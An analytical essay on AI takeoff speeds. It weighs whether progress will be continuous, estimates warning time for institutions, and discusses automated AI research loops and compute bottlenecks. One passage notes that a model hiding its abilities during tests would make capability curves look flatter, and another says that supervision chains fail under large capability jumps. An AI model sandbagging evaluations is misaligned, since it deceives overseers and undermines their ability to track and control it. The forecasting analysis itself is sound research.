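Spending more on known methods explains less of AI progress now than it did for GPT-3. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale). If efficiency grows sixfold, as the benchmark-based estimate suggests, compute accounts for 47%. Some of the efficiency gains also come from spending on researchers and experiments, but no known scaling law predicts what researchers will find.

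With o1, OpenAI also made a small leap by using compute in a new way, without a matching leap in total resources.

The claim that resources won't jump has held up best. In a September 2021 debate, Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the field, having spent $100 billion on research in its whole history, spent $1 trillion in a single year (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Nothing like that has happened. The four largest spenders have less than doubled their budgets each year, and a state project of the size Shah imagined would now put that state less than a year ahead.

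Christiano also estimated in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected this to reach trillions. Yudkowsky answered that such a future sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Total AI investment is now approaching $1 trillion a year. It has grown much as Christiano expected, although most of it pays for data centres and revenue is far below the trillions he also thought likely.

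Shah's conclusion would probably hold even if his premises were false, because when effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, no plausible budget or insight could put AI ten years ahead of its trend.

Much shorter leads could still matter. AI Impacts lists two outcomes that arguably require a large discontinuity: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and a single deployment that matters more than all the others. The group may be underrating short leads in a fast-moving field, because two years of progress at the recent rate multiplies effective compute by 225.

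### A smooth average can hide a jump

Kokotajlo thought that Shah and the other commenters made jumps sound harder to achieve than they are. A jump in any strategically important ability would be enough.

Suppose each of n abilities has a chance p of a large jump in any year, and the jumps are independent. The chance of at least one jump in t years is then

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

At the historical rate of about 0.1% a year, a single ability has a 1% chance of a large jump within ten years. With five abilities the chance of at least one jump is 5%, and with fifty it is 39%.

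Independence is a generous assumption, because the same model supplies all of these abilities and they tend to improve together. That is why Epoch AI can summarise dozens of benchmarks in one number. The number of abilities that could shift power between countries or companies is also probably closer to five than to fifty.

Shah conceded that his argument did not cover these other metrics. This limits the argument a good deal, since smooth investment then supports only a smooth average.

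An average across capabilities can hide a worrying development in one of them. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI's index stayed near its trend while OpenAI held back its largest training run, partly because Astra showed early signs of critical hacking ability. This does not prove that hacking ability itself jumped, but someone who watched only the index would have had no reason for concern.

### Smooth for whom?

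The writer Gwern Branwen objected to the whole question. He argued that with enough hindsight, archives and variables, anyone can make a development look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic. In his view, it helps nobody if a few specialists saw a number rise for years without knowing what it would lead to. He proposed asking whether the effects were discontinuous for other large groups and the way they make decisions. For example, large ships improved gradually for the people who built them, but he doubted that the Aztecs would have seen the change as gradual.

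Smooth growth can still be too fast to respond to. If cases of a virus double every three days, they rise from one hundred to about one hundred thousand in thirty days. That growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but a government that needs six weeks to approve a response will have a crisis before it makes its first decision.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, gives a similar example for AI. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. Although the growth rate is constant, the year it goes from 5 to 15 produces only a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes all of society.

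Sempere replied that he had not been forcing his cases to look smooth. He had counted wartime radar as a discontinuity, even though engineers developed it through many versions, because it improved so quickly and made German submarines much less effective.

Another commenter said that the claim of continuity is empty if any smooth metric will do, since one can always be found. This objection is fair against loose claims of continuity, but not against AI Impacts' test, which uses a fixed threshold. Grace (2020) reports five robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years of progress, in addition to the ten large ones, so continuity failed the test fifteen times.

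Gwern's objection leaves Shah's conclusion standing but makes it less useful. What institutions need to know is how long they have between noticing a problem and losing the ability to respond:

warning time = ln(M / N) / ln(g)

How long a government has to respond depends on how fast effective compute grows and on the gap between the level at which the government notices and the level at which it is too late to act. Davidson guesses that going from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them would require a 10,000-fold increase. At fifteenfold growth a year, that increase takes 3.4 years. A government that first notices at the lower level and takes four years to pass and enforce a law would be too late, even though nothing had jumped.

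Smoothness still has some value here, because institutions can gain time by noticing earlier, which a real jump would not allow. If they start to pay attention at a hundredth of the original level, they gain another 1.7 years.

### An industry or an invention

Yudkowsky disagrees more fundamentally with this reasoning. He expects plenty of money to go into AI but doubts that it will go to the right place. In their discussion, Christiano and colleagues said that a central question is whether general AI will resemble a single innovation or the output of a whole industry.

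Yudkowsky's examples are the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor. People were spending heavily on transport and weapons, but the prototypes that mattered were outside the main areas of spending. He says that he and Christiano disagree about whether anyone could spend $1 billion on the key path to general AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. As Yudkowsky understands it, Christiano's view rules this out and would require a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that people could discover but few yet know.

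Yudkowsky also argues from evolution that a small change to a mind can make it far more general, and that AI researchers could come across such a change. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave an easy improvement unused for a long time. The Astral Codex Ten post compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the company sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they should find easy and valuable improvements early.

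Reasoning training is a difficult case for that answer. Companies were already spending billions of dollars on language models when o1 appeared, yet none had used the method as effectively before. They had missed something valuable despite competing with each other, but the first reasoning model was only about half a year ahead of the trend, a much smaller jump than the step from chimpanzees to humans.

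Christiano's broader claim is that large leaps happen where few people have invested. A field can "pull an AlphaGo", as Yudkowsky and Christiano call it, only by passing from individual programmers to a large laboratory, which can happen only once. New technologies usually start out crude and attract money as they improve. By the time they are important, they are industries whose best-funded projects have already made the easy improvements. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, needed years of improvement before it mattered much.

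He treats nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what is plausible. In his view, the United States would have had to spend a few more years and tens of billions more dollars to significantly improve destructive power per dollar. He also thinks it matters that the country that built the bomb accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

But Christiano adds that the project took only a couple of per cent of munitions spending, which makes his comparison less reassuring. Two per cent of $1 trillion is $20 billion, less than half of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, so one large company could pay for an AI project of the same relative size. A heavily funded field can still contain a neglected area, and what that area produces doesn't depend on whether researchers call it "AI".

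Leads can also last in established industries. Yudkowsky mentioned TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, which was ahead of competitors investing billions. Christiano guessed in 2021 that rivals would erode Nvidia's lead in AI chips and the high prices it could charge. Nvidia's AI sales instead grew rapidly from 2023. Demand explains much of that growth, but Nvidia's lead did not disappear as soon as it became valuable.

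In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari games. Yudkowsky thought the reported results, if true, falsified Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same problem. A leap past a well-funded competitor is the right kind of evidence to look for, because it counts against Christiano's account, whereas a leap in a neglected game would fit both accounts. But one result in video games is weak evidence about a whole industry.

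Since then, the record of language models has mostly supported Christiano. AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of a neglected field, while GPT-3 was months ahead and the full o1 a little over a year. Part of this difference exists because language models were already improving much faster than Go programs. The record also can't rule out an invention nobody has made yet, which is why Christiano kept pressing Yudkowsky for predictions that could be proven wrong before takeoff.

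Yudkowsky expected AI to keep taking less time to go from first being competent at a narrow task to surpassing the best humans, as it had with Go compared with chess. Christiano expected this progress to take years, not decades. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view, although the benchmark's scoring rule makes progress look more sudden. The Astral Codex Ten post reports that Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

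### One laboratory two years ahead

Suppose a laboratory suddenly has a model two years, or a factor of 225 in effective compute, ahead of every rival.

Spending alone could not produce this lead today, even with all the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have gained a factor of 12 by putting every chip it owned into one run. If the laboratory had gained as much in the same way, better methods would still have to supply a factor of 19, or about 2.7 years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year.

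In 2018, increased spending could have produced a leap. Hardware for a run 225 times larger than the record would have cost roughly a billion dollars, which several companies could have paid. Shah's argument implies that leaps become less likely overall as the room for a leap in spending shrinks. But it also implies that any leap that does happen is more likely to have come from a discovery, and discoveries are what forecasters predict worst.

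Christiano would find such a lead surprising and look first for an ordinary explanation. Yudkowsky would find it less surprising. Neither drew up a list of signs, but their accounts lead to different expectations:

| Evidence | If AI behaves like an industry | If the lead came from an invention |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's budget | Large orders for chips and power in earlier years, or chips moved from other work | Similar to rivals' budgets, or smaller |
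| Staffing | Large teams doing much the same work as rivals | A small team on a problem that others had ignored |
| Methods | Mostly published, with results near the old scaling curve | Unpublished, with results far above that curve |
| Earlier versions | Weaker products that already earned money | A prototype that few people had used |
| Rivals that spend more | Close the gap as their chips arrive | Fall short until they learn the method |
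| Rivals that copy | Gain little, because they know most of it already | Catch up abruptly once the method leaks |

How quickly rivals catch up depends heavily on what they can learn. Rivals that stay on the normal trend reach the leader's present level in two years. If their methods stopped improving and they could only buy more compute, increasing it fivefold a year, they would need 3.4 years. Under MIRI's estimates of catch-up progress, they would need only 11 to 15 months if their compute also kept growing. The leader would meanwhile move further ahead.

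Copying can be even faster. DeepSeek, for example, roughly matched o1 within months of o1-preview's release. Once rivals see that a method works, they know where to look, even if the inventor publishes no details.

If a company quietly moved most of its chips from serving customers to training, its total spending would look normal, and outsiders could easily mistake the result for an invention. An inspector with access to the company's records could tell the difference by checking how much compute the training run used and how well the company's previous method performs at that scale.

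### What a forecaster should do differently

Jumps in spending usually come with some warning, while a discovery may give none. One commenter in a related discussion was more hopeful, arguing that new ideas usually start out worse than the methods they replace, and that in important fields people notice and fund them well before they overtake those methods. Outsiders get this warning only if the early, weak versions are public.

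The cause of a jump also affects who could lead. If the jump comes from spending, the likely leaders are a few companies and perhaps two governments. A discovery could come from a smaller group, although methods that work better at scale still favour whoever can afford a huge training run. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, many competing actors shape the outcome of a gradual takeoff, so it makes sense to build up the ability to influence companies and governments. In a sudden takeoff, the post argues, a single group may control the outcome, so safety researchers need to have their technical work ready beforehand.

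A forecaster can monitor spending through chip orders, power contracts and the share of chips used for training. Signs of a new method would be different, such as a laboratory that stops publishing on a topic, specialists who move to that laboratory together, or small models that improve unusually fast as compute grows. Revenue and economic growth could give poor warning of a jump from either cause. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep powerful prototypes out of most of the economy until it is too late. A model that hides its abilities during tests would also make capability curves look flatter than they are.

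The size of the step from one model to the next matters for safety even when progress over time looks smooth. *takes on takeoff* points out that some proposals for controlling AI have each system supervise a slightly smarter one, which works only if there is no big jump in ability between them. A developer that skips two generations could break this chain of supervision while staying on the long-run trend.

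Neither cause determines how fast takeoff will be. As *continuity assumptions* points out, a smooth rise can be steep enough to look like a step from far away. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling came immediately after the four-year one, output would quadruple in five years, compared with about fifty at the present growth rate.

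## When AI systems supply the research labour

A company that wants more researchers normally has to hire them. Once an AI system can do the same work, the company can run more copies of it on chips it already owns. If a company with 1,000 researchers starts running 9,000 copies of an equally capable AI, its research labour rises tenfold, perhaps within days. This is a jump in resources, but the copies work on new methods, so the result appears as a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

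The two questions for sorting jumps are then misleading. If the copies find a training method that needs a tenth of the compute, the jump looks technical because the new method would have worked on the old budget. But a forecaster who knew how many chips the laboratory had and how good its AI was could have predicted roughly how much the copies would discover. Under the rule for hiring, this is a resource discontinuity as long as the copies discover no more than the same number of researchers usually would.

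Better methods can also increase the workforce. If a discovery halves the compute that each copy needs, the laboratory can run 18,000 copies instead of 9,000 on the chips it already has.

The workforce could be enormous because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Davidson guesses that, with 2020 methods, AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations to train and 10^16 operations a second to run. If training lasts 100 days, the same chips can then run about 12 trillion copies. By comparison, tens of thousands of people were working on the software of leading AI systems when he wrote. The starting workforce would be smaller if the AI were easier to train. If training took only 10^28 operations and each copy still needed 10^16 a second, the chips could run about 116,000 copies.

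### Davidson's loop step by step

Davidson's model covers chip design and the wider economy as well as software. Each round of the simulation goes as follows:

1. The model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts that figure into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. In Davidson's best guess, 10^32 operations (with 2020 methods) correspond to 20% of tasks and 10^36 to all of them.
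3. AI takes over those tasks in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy, and people move to the remaining tasks.
4. Research effort rises with both human investment and automation. If each of them doubles effort, the total is four times as high.
5. More effort improves software and chips. Each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and five doublings of operations per dollar.
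6. Economic output grows, which pays for a larger training run, and the next round begins.

Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to AI's value when it can do about 6% of tasks, and that human investment then speeds up. The labour and equipment devoted to chip research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap.

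Automation has a modest effect at first. If AI does half of all research tasks, people can put twice as much effort into the other half, so output at least doubles. AI can do far more than people on its half, but the human tasks limit total output. In Davidson's formulas, the gain is between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, where x is the share of tasks AI does. The gain is between twofold and eightfold when AI does half the tasks, and between fourfold and 64-fold when it does three-quarters.

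| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with automation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 2.9 |

Automation therefore shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Takeoff is faster in the median simulation than in the best guess, partly because many simulations use a smaller gap between the two levels of AI and others treat research as easier to automate than other work.

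The forecast is about what AI could do and does not mean that everyone will lose their job within three years. Once AI can do all cognitive tasks, Davidson expects it to become far better than people at almost all of them in less than a year.

Some of the rates he assumed already look slow. He assumed that the efficiency of training methods doubled every two and a half years, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate that it doubles every eight months. A faster rate would shorten the time he forecast.

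### When the loop speeds up by itself

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops, of which the one in software is the classic case. It matters most for Shah's argument because it could run without any new investment in chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe software progress with this equation:

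dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, F is research effort and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, because some of them duplicate each other's work. In the long run, each doubling of effort produces r doublings of efficiency, where

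r = λ / (1 − φ)

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and compute doesn't limit experiments, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI copies and therefore the research effort. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is below 1, progress slows with each round.

Davidson thinks the first doubling after full automation would take a month or less. The table starts from one month and assumes no duplicated work.

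| r | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | 25 months |
| 1 | Always one month | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter than the last | 6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter than the last | 3 months |

A 1,000-fold gain would take more than six years at a rate of threefold a year. Even a loop that slows down could bring much faster progress than any so far, because it starts with a huge increase in labour.

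Davidson's figure of 1.25 software doublings per doubling of research spending is an estimate of r, though he calls the spending data behind it shaky. Two years later, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges extended below it. Ho and Whitfill warn that both the research inputs and the resulting progress are poorly measured.

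In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a shortcut to estimate r. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. They take both to grow threefold a year, which makes r exactly 1. With the same growth in effort, r would be 0.7 if efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year and 2.1 if it grew tenfold. Researchers have defended both efficiency rates, so the data don't settle whether r is above or below the threshold of 1.

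### Experiments also need compute

AI researchers can propose a thousand training methods in an afternoon, but someone has to test them, and testing takes chips. Economists describe this kind of constraint with an *elasticity of substitution*, a number that shows how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If compute and labour have equal weight,

research output = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

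where K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

Suppose compute K and labour L both start at 1, and labour rises to 10 while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 1, output rises to √10, or 3.2 times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times. At that lower elasticity, even a million times the labour could not raise output above 2, because testing each idea would still require compute.

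| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so if it can easily replace labour, the companies should have greatly increased their compute per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

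The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing ones. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would achieve nothing.

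The first estimate allows the loop to accelerate on existing chips. The second allows this only if φ is above 1, meaning that each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone would then already have been enough for an explosion.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

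One reply to the compute objection is that good researchers waste fewer experiments. They choose better ideas, test them on smaller models and stop hopeless runs early. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, add that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and that AI could keep speeding both up.

Whitfill and Wu's second model shows why reducing the compute needed for experiments may not be enough. A better algorithm improves the experiment and the frontier model equally, so a laboratory with the same chips can still run only the same number of full-sized tests. The laboratory can overcome this limit only if researchers learn to predict the behaviour of large models from models that are smaller relative to the frontier. AI might become much better at this than people, but the failed innovations in GPT-4.5's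 development are a reason for doubt.

People can be a bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, derives a ceiling on research capacity while some tasks still require people, even if compute for running AI is unlimited:

ceiling = human labour / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of research tasks AI can do, and σ measures how well the tasks substitute for one another. With σ at 0.5, automating half the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold. The limit rises to 100-fold at 90% and 10,000-fold at 99%. Davidson's upper limit uses the same formula with an elasticity of two-thirds. Progress from 90% to 99% could therefore matter far more than progress from zero to 50%, even though it automates far fewer tasks.

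### What the laboratories measured in 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues collected several other figures, most of which also come from the companies themselves.

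| Measure | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic, rated by its own models |
| Productivity gain from using Claude | About fourfold | Anthropic's survey of its staff |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 1.4-fold to twofold | METR's survey of technical workers |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eightfold since 2024 | Anthropic |
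| Research decisions on which Claude beat people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute used to run coding AI | 100-fold rise in six months | OpenAI |

These measures are all rising, but none directly shows the pace of AI progress. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as many useful discoveries. People also misjudge their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. On research benchmarks, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to improve a well-defined program, but they solve few of the complex debugging problems.

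Anthropic also says it has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. This is compatible with the 26% figure. If Claude did 26% of research tasks without any help, Davidson's formulas would predict a gain between 1.35-fold and 2.5-fold, and the need for supervision should make the actual gain smaller.

OpenAI's figure shows compute turning into labour most directly. If the share of research compute rose 100-fold, it started at no more than 1%, since a share cannot exceed 100%. Within six months, the company had moved chips into a use that had barely existed before.

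### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates to check whether AI research could already accelerate without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which is r;
- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI;
- the extra capability that comes from better algorithms.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Capability here is measured on Epoch AI's index, where multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. If r is 1, each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to reach that threshold.

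The measured gain is below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies of coding did not clearly show any benefit from AI. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

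That conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 2.1, the threshold would be 7% per point and the loop would already be past it. The 9% may be too high for the reason already given. It is also an average over 18 months in which AI became far more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The calculation is best used to track change over time, because its inputs are too uncertain to conclude much from a single estimate.

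A loop that passes the threshold could soon fall back below it. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to almost nothing, the run still needs at least half as much compute as before. Other parts of the software have limited room for improvement. If the code that operates the chips already uses them at 50% efficiency, better code can at most double that efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and expect the largest gains where results are easy to check. AI could then improve rapidly at optimising software while making slower progress on other work.

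A fixed stock of chips may also limit the value of discoveries, since the largest past insights saved more compute in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until training compute catches up. Their more hopeful explanation for the past pattern is that researchers may have looked for methods suited to huge budgets because they expected budgets to grow. Automated researchers with fixed budgets would look for different methods.

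### Whether such a takeoff would be discontinuous

Davidson's model cannot show that takeoff will be smooth, because he assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort. Outside the model, he estimates about a 6% chance of a single jump of more than ten years' progress around the human level. Ten years is also AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

Automated research alone would probably fall short of that threshold at first. For example, a laboratory might increase its research labour tenfold while its training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If the growth rate of efficiency rises in proportion to research output, efficiency would improve about sevenfold in the first year with an elasticity of 0.5, or 32-fold with an elasticity of 1, instead of threefold. Effective compute would then be four to eleven months ahead of its old trend, or less if ideas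 became harder to find during the year.

A loop that speeds itself up could go further. With r at 1.25, efficiency improves about 1,000-fold in six months, which puts effective compute about two years ahead. For a ten-year lead, efficiency would have to improve at least 580 billion-fold. Under the equation, this could happen within eight months, but only if r stays constant while efficiency rises without limit. The ceilings on particular algorithms make that very unlikely. Davidson expects the output of AI labour to rise by "several" factors of ten. An efficiency gain of five factors of ten would equal 4.3 years of recent growth in effective compute.

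A slower acceleration could build up a ten-year lead without a sudden step. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. At that speed, each year would bring two extra years of progress, so after five years the lead over the old trend would reach ten years. But by then AI Impacts would probably have accepted the faster trend as the current one. So a takeoff driven by automated research could transform the world within a few years and still not count as a discontinuity.

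Total spending on chips is a poor guide to such a takeoff, because a company can run more AI researchers on chips it already has. The share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers, rather than on experiments and human staff, is more useful. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research output from 1% more of that input. If running AI researchers takes a fifth of the budget, 1% more of them should raise output by 0.2%.

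Changes in that share would also help settle the dispute over compute. As AI labour becomes cheaper, its share of spending should rise if it substitutes well for experiments and fall if it substitutes poorly. Early figures will be hard to interpret, because the share also rises whenever AI learns to do new research tasks. A fall in the share while AI was still improving would suggest that experiments had become the bottleneck, and a forecaster should then watch the compute available for them. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on what any laboratory spends on running AI for research, and they ask the companies to release these figures.
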